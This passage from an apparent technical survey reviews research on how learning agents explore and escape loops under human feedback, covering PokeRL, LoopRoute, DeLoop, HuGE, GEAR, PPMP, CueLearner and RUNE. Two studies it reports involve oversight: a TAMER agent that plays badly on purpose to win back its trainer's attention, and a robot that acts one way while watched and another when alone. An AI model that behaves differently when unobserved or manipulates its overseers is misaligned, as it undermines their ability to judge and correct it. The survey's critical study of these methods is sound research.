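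Even then, the robot goes back to the loop once the trigger stops, unless something has changed its estimates. If the reward function is fixed and each pass through the loop earns a net positive reward, exploring elsewhere does not reduce that reward. Howard gives the example of a drive in the Czech Republic on which a satnav kept sending the driver back to a closed motorway. Each diversion took the car off the route, but the satnav did not update its map, so it chose the same road again.

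New feedback can change the agent's estimates if a person is still watching, although it is unlikely to correct a bias. If nobody is giving feedback, the designer can penalise repetition, but this changes the agent's objective.

### Penalising repetition in Pokémon Red

Mudireddy and Patibandla took this approach in PokeRL, though their agents learned from a hand-coded reward, not from human feedback. In early tests, the agents paced between two tiles to collect small rewards for moving, repeatedly pressed the same button, or wandered around places they had already visited.

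The final reward could encourage pacing. It included 0.2 for each unit of distance moved, and the agents used a discount factor of 0.999. If every step covers one unit, pacing forever has a discounted return of 0.2 / (1 − 0.999) = 200. Reaching the tall grass outside town earned 20 and ended the episode. A time limit lowers the return from pacing below 200, but the incentive is the same as in any positive circuit.

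The anti-loop system penalises an agent for visiting a tile more than three times in an episode, and penalises it more heavily after five visits. It also penalises repeated action patterns and repeated returns to the area around an earlier position. Separate penalties apply when the agent presses the A or B button, or stands still, several times in a row. Mudireddy and Patibandla kept most penalties between 0.02 and 0.2 because larger ones had made training collapse.

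The share of "loop episodes" fell from 41.2% in 1,000 episodes before the anti-loop system was added to 4.7% in 1,000 episodes after. An episode counted as a loop if the agent visited one position more than ten times or set off the action-pattern detector more than 20 times. The system penalises almost the same events, so the fall shows that the agents learned to avoid penalties but does not show that they played better. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the penalties from the effect of anything else that changed in between.

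The agents eventually left the house in about 65% of episodes, reached the tall grass in about 60%, and won the first battle around half the time. Mudireddy and Patibandla compare these results with random play but not with agents trained without the penalties, so it is unclear how much the penalties contributed.

They also report a 50% improvement in "exploration efficiency" after adding the button penalties. They measure this by the entropy of the agents' actions, which is higher when the agents use the buttons more evenly. It rose from 1.21 to 1.82 bits. But entropy can rise even when an agent keeps returning to the same places. A robot that circles a block by moving right, down, left and up uses four actions equally often, which gives an entropy of 2 bits.

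The same loop might even earn a bonus, because PokeRL gives a small reward when an agent's last several actions include at least four different ones, as they do in every lap. It also rewards breaking out of a repeated pattern, so an agent could start a pattern just to break it and collect the reward. There is no evidence that the agents did either, but a designer who adds such bonuses should check for both.

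PokeRL's most convincing result came from giving agents a map of the tiles they had already visited, not from a trigger. Mudireddy and Patibandla trained some agents with the map and others without it, both for 300,000 steps. The agents with the map reached an average of 48.1 distinct positions per episode, compared with 34.2 for the others. Some repetition may happen because the agent cannot tell where it has been.

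### Committing to a way out

Howard proposes making a robot that is stuck in a short cycle move out of it and keep going. The rule applies when the robot's positions form a cycle of up to three cells, it keeps returning to recent cells, and it is getting no closer to its goal. The robot then cannot immediately reverse its last move, and entering a recently visited cell carries a small extra penalty. It picks a neighbouring cell closer to the goal and commits to a fixed number of steps before reconsidering.

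The commitment can end early if the route looks too dangerous, a much better plan appears, or the robot sees something that makes its plan outdated. Without these exceptions, a rule that forces the robot to keep moving could force it into danger.

The ban on reversing breaks a loop between two cells, but not the four-step loop, in which the robot never reverses. Howard's rule also needs the distance to the goal, which is a more serious problem for agents trained on human feedback. These agents often don't know that distance, and their learned reward is a poor substitute because a faulty reward can make every lap look like progress. Howard presents the escape rules as proposals and lists measurements that would show whether they work, such as fewer cycles and more progress per step.

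### Handing control to another policy

Yu and colleagues developed LoopRoute, which temporarily hands control of an agent from its usual controller, Jev, to a more capable large language model (LLM). Jev is a fast model that scores a list of allowed actions without first reasoning about them. When Jev proposes an action that the agent has already taken twice in the same state, LoopRoute discards the proposal and has the LLM choose instead. The LLM takes up to two actions before Jev resumes control. LoopRoute does not check whether the agent has escaped the loop, but it calls the LLM again if Jev proposes another repeat.

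LoopRoute identifies a state by features such as the agent's location, inventory and available actions. It leaves out the step number and the agent's history because both change with every step, so including them would make every state look new even when the agent is going in circles.

In one test, the agent had to cool a tomato and put it in a microwave. Jev put the tomato in without cooling it and then kept examining, opening and closing the microwave. When Jev proposed examining it for the third time in the same state, the LLM opened the microwave and took the tomato out. Jev then finished the task by itself on step 34. Without the LLM's help, it had not finished by the 100-step limit.

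Yu and colleagues tested LoopRoute on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, 100 navigation tasks in MapReader and 100 cooking games, all played through text. They also tested a control that replaces the repeated action with Jev's next-best choice and never calls an LLM. The last two rows of the table are averages over seven LLMs.

| Controller | ALFWorld | MapReader | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
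| Jev, with next-best action when it repeats | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Jev with LoopRoute | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
| LLM throughout | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.3% |

Taking the next-best action is a very simple form of forced exploration, and it improved task performance in all three environments. It accounted for about half of LoopRoute's gain in ALFWorld and about two-fifths in the other two. The rest came from having an LLM choose the action. LoopRoute also cost less than using the LLM throughout, by an average of 71% in ALFWorld, 31% in MapReader and 46% in cooking.

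LoopRoute fell furthest behind the LLM in cooking, where some actions are irreversible. A trigger that requires two repeats may fire only after the agent has ruined an ingredient, which exploration cannot restore.

None of these experiments involved human feedback. They also used an LLM that could already do most of the tasks, so the only decision was when to call it. An agent learning a new task from a person usually has no better policy to call on. It can still take the next-best action, but if the person's feedback has been misleading, its ranking of the other actions may be wrong too.

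### Training an agent on its own loops

Chen and colleagues used a trigger during training to make the agent less likely to loop. They studied language models that solve problems by calling tools, mainly in CodeGym, a collection of coding problems turned into interactive tasks. In one task, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It requested the next unvisited server three times and got the same result each time because it had not marked that server as visited.

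Many of these loops were linked to memory. When an agent's history exceeded 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), the system replaced the older part with a summary. Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and 57.3% with summaries. At 300 points taken from these runs, Chen and colleagues deleted the record of the agent's latest completed action. The agent repeated that action 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was present.

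Better summaries would not have prevented all of the repetition. In 25.2% of the summarised runs, the agent repeated an action even though the verbatim record of it was still in its context. Summaries that kept an explicit list of past actions produced about as many loops as ordinary ones.

DeLoop turns loops into training examples. When an action repeats an earlier one and returns the same result, the program marks it as the worse choice. It marks the first later action in the same run that is different and not itself a loop as the better choice. In the server task, the better choice was to mark the server as visited. If the agent never recovers, the program discards the example. The program does not need a label for whether the run succeeded, and 82.6% of the examples came from runs that failed.

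The model learns from these pairs through direct preference optimisation, which trains it on preferences without fitting a separate reward. Let y⁺ be the better action, y⁻ the worse one and x the history before the loop. π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to an action, and π₀(y|x) is the probability before training. The method defines a margin

m = β × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))]

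and minimises −log(1 / (1 + e^(−m))). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with m in place of the difference between two rewards. Here, however, the preference comes from a program that detects repeats, not from a person.

The model learned mainly to avoid the loop, not to favour the recovery. In the training records, the average log-probability of the looping action fell from −40.6 to −132.6, while that of the better action, the recovery, also fell slightly, from −44.0 to −51.1. With β = 0.05, the margin is 0.05 × (−7.1 + 92.0), or about 4.25, and it comes entirely from the fall in the looping action's log-probability.

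Chen and colleagues compared DeLoop with other responses on 300 tasks not used for training. All the results in the table are for Qwen3-8B with summaries.

| Response | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.00 |
| Block exact repeats | 46.7%, counting blocked actions | 25.3% | 14.71 |
| Choose actions more randomly (temperature 0.7) | 63.3% | 29.3% | 16.99 |
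| Penalise loops in reinforcement learning | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.39 |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.67 |

The CodeGym blocker stops a repeated action from running and returns the earlier result with a warning. If only the actions that ran are counted, 5.7% of runs had a loop, slightly fewer than with DeLoop. But the agent still proposed a repeat in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker, and it solved no more tasks. A simple block did improve performance in LoopRoute's tests, perhaps because it replaced the repeated action with a different one instead of returning the earlier result.

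Random choice increased looping, though a designer might expect the opposite. It may have improved task performance, but a difference of about four percentage points on 300 tasks could be chance. Either way, the share of runs with a loop is not a substitute for measuring task performance.

Both sides of each training pair mattered. When Chen and colleagues trained the model only to imitate its recoveries, it still looped in 37.7% of runs. When they kept the looping action as the worse choice but replaced the recovery with a random action from the agent's history, it looped in 41.9%.

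DeLoop also made the agent finish much sooner, which could mean that it had learned to escape loops or just to give up. Chen and colleagues tested the trained model at 250 points where the original agent had looped. It repeated the looping action 6.0% of the time, down from 15.6%, but chose the recorded recovery no more often than before. Instead, it submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6% before training.

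There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose an agent can't tell a new action from a repeat, so each action it takes after its history is summarised has a probability of at least δ of being a loop. If it averages at most ε loops per task (ε here is not the exploration rate), it can average at most ε/δ actions after the summary. Such an agent can only loop less by taking fewer actions. With δ = 0.25 and an average of half a loop per task, the limit is two actions on average.

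The trained model did better than that. Between the 10th and 14th actions of runs that lasted that long, the share of actions that were loops fell from 32.8% to 7.0%. Among runs of 11 to 20 actions, the share with a loop fell from 69.1% to 29.2%. This drop is substantial but much smaller than the overall one, so shorter runs explain part of the overall drop.

Choosing an agent by its looping rate alone can favour a worse one. With a higher learning rate, the model looped in only 0.7% of runs, but it took an average of 1.60 actions per task and solved just 19.3% of tasks.

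Larger models gained more. DeLoop reduced looping in Qwen3-14B from 42.9% of runs to 12.3% and raised its success rate from 45.1% to 52.3%. For Qwen3-32B, looping fell from 38.5% to 12.9% and success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Summaries had lowered each model's success rate by about nine percentage points, and DeLoop recovered about seven.

Chen and colleagues also raised Qwen3-8B's success rate to 30.3% with DeLoop-Mix, a version that adds training pairs from other environments. But a model trained only on those extra pairs solved 31.3% of tasks while still looping in 55.3% of runs, so its success did not come from looping less. DeLoop-Mix reduced looping in each of four other environments, while success rose slightly in two and fell slightly in two.

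DeLoop also reduced useful repetition. Chen and colleagues looked at 80 points where trying again was reasonable because an earlier repeat had returned something new. The original model tried again 51.7% of the time, compared with 36.1% for the trained model.

Neither this research nor the tests of PokeRL and LoopRoute used human feedback. The agents looped because of forgetting, weak planning or rewards that programmers had written. These experiments show that a designer can get agents out of such loops, but they do not test whether a trigger helps when noisy or biased human feedback keeps the agent in one. In that situation, getting a new judgement matters more than breaking the loop, so a designer might do better to use the trigger to show the person the loop and ask about it.

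### Misbehaving when feedback becomes rare

A drop in feedback can also trigger exploration. In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues tested an agent that acted less greedily when its trainer gave less feedback. They reasoned that behaving badly might win back the trainer's attention, and that more feedback would help the agent learn.

Students at the University of Texas taught TAMER agents to play Tetris. After each move, the program updated two numbers:

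a ← 0.2a + f, b ← 0.2b + 1

where f is 1 if the trainer gave feedback on the move and 0 if not. The ratio a/b is the recent feedback frequency. For a trainer who has responded to every move, it is 1. After a single move without feedback it drops to 0.2, and after two it is 0.04, so the agent reacted to very short silences.

The agent ranked its possible moves by predicted reward and chose among the best, the second-best, the one a quarter of the way down, the middle one and the worst. The less often it received feedback, the more likely it was to pick a low-ranked move.

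Knox and colleagues assigned 30 trainers to this agent and 19 to one that always acted greedily. Another 30 taught an agent that misbehaved according to how often a different trainer gave feedback. This third group is a good control because its agents misbehaved just as much, but not in response to their own trainers.

To measure performance, the researchers froze each learned reward at intervals and had an agent play 20 games greedily with it. Agents that had acted greedily during training cleared significantly more lines than those that had misbehaved in response to their own trainer (p = 0.015) or another agent's trainer (p = 0.024). Every agent played greedily in the test, so the misbehaving agents must have learned worse rewards. They also did not get significantly more feedback than the greedy agents.

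Knox and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the method can increase feedback. They base this on the trainers whose agents had consistently cleared more than ten lines per game, because a deliberately bad move only stands out if the agent usually plays well. In this group, the ten trainers with the responsive agent gave somewhat more feedback than the 16 with the greedy agent, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). Selecting trainers by their results may also have biased the comparison, since people who managed to teach a misbehaving agent could be unusually persistent.

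The learned rewards may have been worse because feedback on bad moves was less useful. An agent needs to tell the best move from the second-best, but feedback on bad moves mostly helps it tell bad moves from terrible ones. The reward model was also fairly simple, so fitting the bad moves may have made it less accurate about the good ones. Or the trainers may have become frustrated and judged less carefully. Knox and colleagues suggest testing this by relabelling the same moves with a fixed rule instead of the trainers' feedback. If the misbehaving agents still did worse, the choice of moves would be the cause.

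They also argue that these moves were neither exploitation nor exploration, because the agent made them to influence the trainer, not to learn about the moves. For a designer, this distinction matters less than the result: the learner got feedback on behaviour it did not need to know about, and its reward model got worse.

### Why random actions are hard to judge

Deep COACH, which trains a neural network on a person's approval and disapproval, has the agent act greedily because people find random actions hard to judge. If a robot has learned to turn right at a junction and suddenly turns left, its teacher may not know whether it has forgotten the lesson, found a shortcut or moved at random.

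In fast tasks, the delay in the trainer's feedback adds to the confusion. In the mountain-car task, TAMER spreads the credit for each of the trainer's key presses over about three moves. If one of those moves was random, it receives some of the praise that the trainer meant for the other two. The reward model can therefore overrate a bad random move made during good driving.

This is a reason to prefer a trigger that keeps the agent on one alternative long enough for a person to see what it is doing. A designer could also have the agent announce that it is about to try something new, as long as the announcement does not influence the person's judgement.

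### Exploring only while the teacher is watching

*Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018) describes a robot that explores while someone is watching and repeats approved actions when nobody is. This is almost the opposite of misbehaving when feedback stops. The paper gives the example of a robot that can already put cups away but is looking for a faster method. If it experiments while its owner is out, it may leave broken glass for them to find.

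The method is a version of policy shaping. In each state, the robot keeps one list of actions the teacher has seen and another of actions that have received more approval than disapproval. While someone is watching, the robot has a 50% chance of trying an action the teacher has not seen in that state. Otherwise it picks an approved one. When nobody is watching, it picks only from the approved actions. If the list it needs is empty, it uses ordinary policy shaping.

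Kessler Faulkner and colleagues first tested this in a simulation in which a robot pushed a cup around a table of 48 squares. The target was at the edge, so the robot risked pushing the cup off. The robot earned 100 points for reaching the target, lost 125 if the cup fell, and lost 1 for most other moves. A simulated teacher labelled 90% of the moves it watched, always correctly.

The new method earned 44% more reward than ordinary policy shaping when the teacher watched only two sessions of ten episodes out of 100, 26% more when the teacher watched half of the time, and 6% more when the teacher watched constantly. All three differences were significant. Under constant attention, the methods differed only in how they explored, so the small gain there suggests that most of the benefit came from behaving cautiously when the teacher wasn't watching.

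The researchers then ran the task on a real robot and used data from ten people, each of whom taught it with one of the two methods. Each person watched ten episodes, sat behind a curtain for five, came back for four and left for the last one. Over these 20 episodes, the new method did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.79). When the researchers continued each robot's training in simulation, the new method's advantage was larger but still not significant (p = 0.085).

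In both experiments the robot knew in advance when someone would be watching. A robot in a home would have to work this out from a camera or other sensor, and a person looking at the robot may be thinking about something else. The feedback was also almost free of errors, because the simulated teacher never made a mistake and the people's labels closely matched the ones it would have given. With noisier labels, one mistaken approval could put a bad action on the approved list, and the robot might then repeat it for as long as it was alone.

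## Using feedback to guide exploration without making it the goal

A mistaken approval does lasting damage when the same label affects both what an agent tries and what it ends up doing. A designer can separate these effects by using human feedback to guide exploration and another signal, such as a correct task reward, to determine what the agent learns to do. Policy shaping with a task reward separates them only partly, because the labels keep influencing the agent's choices for as long as it consults them.

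Suppose a child is looking for a lost key while a parent calls out "warmer" or "colder". A parent who is wrong sends the child to the wrong room, but can't change what counts as the key. The mistake only wastes time, provided that the child knows what the key looks like, sometimes looks where the parent didn't point, and can search the wrong room safely. If the key is upstairs and the child never leaves the kitchen, the search fails.

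### Human Guided Exploration

In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) built this separation into a method called Human Guided Exploration (HuGE). It suits tasks where the goal is to reach a particular state, such as a robot in a certain place or blocks in a certain arrangement. In their Four Rooms task, an agent starts in the bottom right room and has to reach a spot in the top right one. A wall separates the two rooms, so the agent must go through the other two.

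A person looks at two states the agent has visited and says which is closer to the goal, or clicks "I don't know". A neural network learns a distance d to the goal from these answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula with −d in place of the total reward.

The program then picks one visited state, the "breadcrumb", for the agent to return to. It uses Boltzmann sampling, which picks each state with probability proportional to e^(−αd), where d is the state's learned distance, so states with shorter distances are more likely. α sets how strongly the ranking affects the choice. At α = 0, every visited state is equally likely. At α = 1, a state whose learned distance is 2 lower than another's is about seven times as likely to be picked.

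Next, the agent travels from the start towards the breadcrumb, using the policy it has learned so far. When it arrives, gets stuck or runs out of time, it makes random moves for a fixed number of steps. Random moves from the start would rarely get the agent through several rooms, but from a well-chosen breadcrumb it only has to go a little further than it has been before.

Finally, the agent learns from wherever it went, intended or not, through hindsight relabelling. If it sets out for the doorway and ends up in a corner, it has still recorded a route to the corner. The program stores each action as an example of how to reach the states that came later in the same episode, and a neural network learns to imitate these examples.

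This last step doesn't use the person's answers. If they wrongly send the agent to a corner, the agent still learns a correct way to get to that corner. Torne and colleagues call the resulting policies unbiased, which slightly overstates the case because the agent imitates routes it has taken. If the guidance has only ever led it along a roundabout route, it learns that route.

### Guiding exploration compared with supplying the reward

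Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on six simulated tasks. In the main comparison, a program generated the labels from a reward function the researchers wrote for each task. One baseline fitted a reward to labels of the same kind and trained an agent to maximise it. Another trained an agent directly on the hand-written reward. The table shows the average final distance from the goal over four runs. Each task has its own scale, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

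| Task | HuGE | Labels used as a reward | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Large maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pushing a puck around walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Opening three things in a kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Stacking three blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Building a castle from four blocks | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

In all six tasks, HuGE finished closer to the goal than the agent that used labels as a reward. It is hard to attribute this to protection from wrong labels, because in the four manipulation tasks, agents did about as badly with the exact reward that had generated the labels (last column). Both comparison agents also learned with PPO, a standard method that improves a policy by trial and error, while HuGE used a different algorithm. Their failures may have more to do with PPO, or with the shape of the hand-written rewards, than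 with the labels. In the maze, however, PPO succeeded with the exact reward and failed with the reward fitted to the labels.

In a further test, the researchers recruited 109 acquaintances in 13 countries, who gave 2,678 labels for the kitchen task, mostly in sessions of a couple of minutes. The agent did better with these labels than with the program's or with labels from a group of four people, though that group gave only 1,670. A real robot arm started with five demonstrations and learned to pick up and place objects over 20 hours or more, using about 130 labels from one person.

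### Noisy, vague and missing labels

Torne and colleagues tested the effect of noise in Four Rooms by adding random errors to the distances a simulated teacher compared. More noise slowed the agent's learning but did not prevent it. At a noise level of 1, the learned ranking had three peaks, only one of them at the goal. The agent divided its visits among the three and learned to reach them all. They argue that an agent maximising the same ranking as a reward could have settled on a wrong peak.

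If a noise level of 1 means a standard deviation of 1 on each distance, the noise is large compared with the start's distance from the goal, which is about 1.6. The teacher would put two places one room apart in the wrong order about 36% of the time, but its errors would average out because it would still be right more often than wrong.

The researchers also tested a teacher that answered only when one state was clearly closer to the goal than the other. In another test, they froze the ranking before the agent had found the last room. The agent still reached the goal both times, but took longer. These results support the claim that poor guidance mainly slows the agent down, but none of the tests used a teacher that consistently misled it.

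### When the guidance is consistently wrong

Torne and colleagues say that learning still converges to the optimal solution when feedback is incorrect or absent. They give no proof, and the claim needs conditions.

A teacher in Four Rooms might ignore the walls and judge by straight-line distance. The goal is directly above the start room, so this teacher would rate places along that room's top wall as closer to the goal than the doorway that leads out.

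A small calculation shows what this could cost. Suppose the agent has visited 100 places in the start room, including the doorway, and the learned ranking rates the other 99 equally. The agent can leave only by choosing the doorway as its breadcrumb, and random moves from there take it into the next room one time in ten. If the teacher compares the doorway correctly with the other places a share p of the time, a well-fitted ranking with α = 1 selects the doorway with probability

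P(doorway) = p / (p + 99(1 − p))

The second column below shows the average number of episodes before the agent gets out. The third shows the same average when the agent ignores the ranking in a randomly picked half of its episodes and chooses among all visited places with equal probability.

| Comparisons the teacher gets right | Ranking always used | Ranking used half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20 | 39 |
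| 70% | 430 | 610 |
| 50% (guessing) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 2,300 | 1,400 |
| 1% | 98,000 | 2,000 |

A teacher who is right 70% of the time is still better than no teacher. With one who is right 1% of the time, the agent takes about a hundred times as long as it would alone. If the teacher is always wrong, the fitted distance to the doorway keeps growing during training, and the probability that the agent chooses the doorway approaches zero.

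The agent can eventually reach the goal only if every useful state it has visited keeps some minimum chance of being selected, random moves can take it from one region to the next, and it can return to what it has found. Ignoring the feedback some of the time guarantees the minimum chance of selection. In the example, this raises the number of episodes needed with good advice from 20 to 39, and limits the number needed with bad advice to about twice that of exploring without a teacher.

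Even when these conditions hold, the agent may take longer to reach the goal than the designer can wait. If biased guidance never leads it there in the time available, the agent will have learned correct routes only to other places, and it must extrapolate from them when it attempts to reach the goal. The designer can detect this failure without the teacher's feedback by checking whether the agent reached the goal.

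### Learning without returning to the start

HuGE returns the agent to the start after every episode. With a real robot, somebody has to do this by hand or build a mechanism for it. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) introduces a successor called GEAR for robots that continue from wherever they stop.

Without a reset, the robot may be unable to reach a place it has visited before from where it is now. HuGE's ranking doesn't account for this, so in simulation it often chose unreachable subgoals and the agent got trapped. GEAR first estimates how often its data contain a path from the current state to each candidate, and discards candidates that fall below a threshold. It then chooses among the rest by learned distance. If none remain, the robot moves at random. After reaching the goal, the robot returns to the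 start and repeats the process.

GEAR outperformed HuGE on four simulated tasks with a simulated teacher. Balsells and colleagues also trained GEAR on human labels in Four Rooms and found that 445 labels from 66 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers worked about as well as expert labels.

Two tests used real robots, each starting with about ten demonstrations. A wheeled robot learned to cross a living room full of obstacles, guided by 453 labels from 40 workers over eight hours. A robot arm learned to push a bowl across a table, guided by 200 labels from 22 workers over one hour. Someone still had to nudge the object out of a corner about every 30 minutes. The robots improved during training, but Balsells and colleagues do not report a comparison with robots trained without labels, so it is unclear how much the feedback contributed.

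The crowd's feedback was also more reliable than an unfiltered crowd's would have been. Each worker in the Four Rooms test answered 12 questions, four of which had known answers. The researchers rejected anyone who got more than one of these four wrong or was unsure about more than one, which removed 12 of the 78 participants. This is a sensible way to exclude people who misunderstood the task, but it also removes much of the bias that would have made the test harder for the method.

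### Weighing a correction against the agent's uncertainty

A person can also guide exploration one action at a time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration* (Scholten, Wout and colleagues, 2019) does this with Predictive Probabilistic Merging of Policies (PPMP). The person presses a key to say that an action, such as the force on a pendulum, should have been larger or smaller, and the program decides the size of the correction.

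The program bases the size on how uncertain the agent is. Its policy network has ten heads, each of which proposes an action. If V is the variance of the proposals and F is a fixed variance that stands for the imprecision of human feedback, then

G = V / (V + F)

correction = (0.25 + 0.5G) × the range of the action

When the heads disagree, G is close to 1 and the correction covers up to three quarters of the range. As the heads come to agree, the correction shrinks towards a quarter. Scholten and colleagues kept this minimum so that people would always see their feedback have an effect.

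In practice, the weighing is cruder than it looks. Scholten and colleagues set F to 10⁻⁸, so G falls to a half only when the standard deviation of the proposals drops to 0.0001. Nearly every correction is therefore close to the maximum size until the heads agree almost exactly.

The agent carries out the corrected action and learns from the task reward that follows, so a wrong correction gives it a correctly scored example of a poor action. A second network learns to predict the corrections so that the person does not have to repeat them. The agent then takes either its own proposed action or the predicted correction, whichever it expects to earn more reward.

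That last comparison is only useful once the agent has learned something about reward, so the program leaves it off until step 4,000. The predicted corrections start at step 1,500 and are in control until then. Scholten (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration*, the thesis that accompanies the paper, shows that wrong feedback hurts performance during this period. On the pendulum task, reversing the direction of up to 30% of a simulated teacher's corrections lowered performance mainly between the 10th and 20th episodes, with no apparent difference by the 50th.

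The same errors did much more harm to DCOACH, which learns from corrections alone and is a different method from Deep COACH. In the mountain-car task, almost every DCOACH run with wrong corrections failed to reach the top. Because DCOACH never received the reward, the comparison shows how valuable a correct reward is when feedback is unreliable, but it does not isolate the benefit of using feedback only for exploration.

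Three people also taught both methods, and each person taught each method four times per task. On the pendulum, PPMP did about as well as with the simulated teacher, while DCOACH failed in 11 of its 12 runs. In the mountain-car task, people gave PPMP much less feedback after about 25 episodes, presumably because they thought it had finished learning. Its performance dropped and later recovered as it kept learning from the reward.

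PPMP can also outperform its teacher. In a simulated moon landing, the agent learned to land even though its teacher, a program, could fly the craft but not land it. Scholten and colleagues did not test a teacher that steered the craft away from the ground, and their method assumes that feedback agrees with the goal.

### A test from 2025

*CueLearner* tests the same separation with hints such as "more to the left". A neural network learns from the hints how to adjust the agent's actions. The agent collects experience with these adjustments, while a sparse task reward trains its policy. The network guides the agent only every second episode and stops after a set number of episodes, which leaves room for the agent's own exploration, much like ignoring HuGE's ranking half the time.

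In a billiards game that gave a reward only for pocketing a ball, 500 to 1,000 hints from a simulated teacher cut training time by about a third. Getting the same speed-up from good/bad labels took about five times as many judgements. In a navigation task with a simulated four-legged robot, an unguided agent learned almost nothing, but 350 to 500 hints were enough for it to succeed, compared with almost ten times as many good/bad labels.

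Both kinds of feedback guided exploration, so these results show which labels carry more information, but not whether feedback works better as a guide for exploration than as a reward. In the navigation task, a simple rule that moved the robot towards the goal guided exploration about as well as demonstrations did, so a designer might not have needed a teacher.

For the final test, the researchers gave 500 hints themselves in under 40 minutes. They trained a policy in simulation, and a real robot used it to get through several obstacle courses with few collisions. None of the experiments included deliberately wrong hints, so they did not test whether the unguided episodes protect against a bad teacher.

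### When the design is unavailable

These methods all need a definition of success that does not depend on the labels. HuGE and GEAR need a goal state and a way to recognise it. PPMP and *CueLearner* need a correct task reward. Christiano and colleagues' backflipping robot had neither. A robot that has just done a backflip may end up standing exactly as it began, so people judged the backflip by watching it, and their judgement was the only definition of success. In such cases, feedback has to be the objective, and the designer needs extra information to correct any bias in it.

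A task can also have a clear goal but no reward function. Torne and colleagues taught a robot arm to draw the letter U, using 150 labels from one person over six hours. They used a picture of the finished letter as the goal and measured success by asking two people to score the drawings from 0 to 10. They could not have used this method if the task had been to draw something cheerful, because no single picture defines that.

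A correct goal state may leave out details people care about. The goal "the cup is in the cupboard" doesn't rule out a route that knocks a glass off the table, so an agent that learns only to reach the goal may take that route. If people object to how the agent behaves on the way, their feedback has to influence the final policy.

*CueLearner* shows both the benefit and the risk of doing this. After about 500 hints, the simulated robot passed obstacles on the side its teacher preferred in 96% of cases and reached the goal no less often. But in a building unlike those it had trained in, letting the learned model correct the robot's direction by up to 180 degrees lowered its success rate from 68% to 61% and raised its collision rate from 4% to 21%. An exact route planner allowed to make equally large corrections raised success to 93%, so the problem was the learned model's errors. If those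 errors had occurred during training, they would only have produced some bad experience.

Feedback described as guidance can still change the goal. *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) updates the agent's policy in two steps. The first increases the task reward, and the second moves the policy towards behaviour that people preferred. The preferences steer exploration, but they also change the policy directly, so biased ones could keep it from the best behaviour even after the agent has found it. A designer can tell the two designs apart by asking what would happen if every label were reversed after the agent had explored everything. HuGE's training examples would stay the same, but the second step of Wang and colleagues' update would change.

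## Directing exploration to where the learned reward is uncertain

When people's judgements are the only definition of success, a designer can't use HuGE or similar methods, in which labels only guide the search. The designer can still direct the agent to behaviour whose learned reward is most uncertain, so that people judge that behaviour next. Designers usually measure this uncertainty by fitting several reward models, called an ensemble, to the same feedback and checking how much their predictions differ.

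### A bonus for disagreement

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method of this kind called RUNE. It trains three neural networks on the same preferences. Each network starts from different random settings and receives the labels in different random batches, so the three should agree about behaviour that the labels cover well and differ about behaviour that they don't. The agent then earns a bonus for the disagreement:

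reward = mean prediction + w × standard deviation of the predictions

Here w is the weight of the bonus.

Suppose a robot arm can either pull a drawer handle or push it. The three models score pulling 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and they all score pushing 0.6. Pulling has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √((0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/3), or about 0.245. Pushing has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0, so its value is 0.6 for any w. Adding w times the standard deviation to the mean gives pulling a value of 0.622 when w = 0.5, so the arm pulls, but only 0.598 when w = 0.4, so it pushes.

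Without a bonus, the arm would never pull the handle, so nobody could judge the result. With one, people can compare clips of pulling, which should bring the three predictions closer together and so shrink the bonus. The arm then keeps pulling if the predictions settle near 0.8 and goes back to pushing if they settle near 0.2.

The choice of formula for the standard deviation can change the outcome. Some formulas divide by one less than the number of models, which gives 0.3 here, so the arm would tie at w = 0.4.

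Liang and colleagues used a much smaller weight, which started at 0.05 and halved about every 700, 7,000 or 70,000 training steps, depending on the setting. RUNE limits each prediction to between −1 and 1, so the bonus starts at no more than about 0.05 per step. A bonus of that size can change which of two steps scores higher only when their predicted rewards are close.

After each round of feedback, the program recalculates the mean and the bonus for all its stored experience. Behaviour that people have just clarified therefore loses its bonus at once, even in old recordings.

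### Results with error-free labels

Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. The teacher was a program that compared clips by their true reward, without error. For most tasks, they added RUNE to PEBBLE, a preference-learning method in which the agent first explores by itself to produce varied behaviour for the teacher to compare. For Button Press, they added it to another method, PrefPPO. They ran each task with a larger and a smaller number of labels and averaged the final success rates over five runs.

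| Task | Labels | Success without bonus | Success with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 10,000 / 5,000 | 98% / 94% | 100% / 99% |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 / 5,000 | 80% / 80% | 100% / 90% |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 / 2,500 | 66% / 64% | 80% / 80% |
| Door Open | 4,000 / 2,000 | 100% / 90% | 100% / 100% |
| Door Close | 1,000 / 500 | 100% / 80% | 100% / 100% |
| Window Close | 1,000 / 500 | 94% / 86% | 100% / 99% |
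| Button Press | 20,000 / 10,000 | 46% / 35% | 64% / 51% |

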